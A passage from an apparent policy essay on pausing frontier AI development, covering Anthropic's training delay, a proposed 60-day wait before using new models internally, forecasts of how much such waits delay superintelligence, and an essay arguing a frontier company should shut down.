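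Amodei rejects a halt, paid or unpaid. Ortutay quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. If he means this, the government would have to pay Anthropic to stop only if the two disagreed about whether the danger was too great.

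### What developers have done without payment

The July statement asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but it did not commit its signatories to slow down. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, so the request came from people who could slow their own companies as well as from junior staff.

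By early September some developers had temporarily slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A paid agreement would have to meet the same standard, because a payer cannot enforce a promise that the company can change whenever it likes.

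Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and its protection from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research with existing models continues during the delay, which probably explains most of the difference.

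The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Amodei proposed that all developers wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to waits of 14 and 60 days. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the 60-day wait adds only about four months.

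*A frontier AI company should shut down* asks one developer to do much more. The usual objection is that the most careful company would have to give up its safety research, but the essay argues that such research is doing little to reduce the risk of AI taking over. It also suggests a less drastic option, in which the company spends its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out. Anthropic could afford this for some time, since the $81 billion from its flotation would cover the $50 billion needed to pay 5,000 researchers for ten years and leave $31 billion for computing. But its shareholders invested that money for profit and might sue, an objection the essay also considers. A buyer could remove this objection by purchasing their shares, though the other laboratories would still be free to race.
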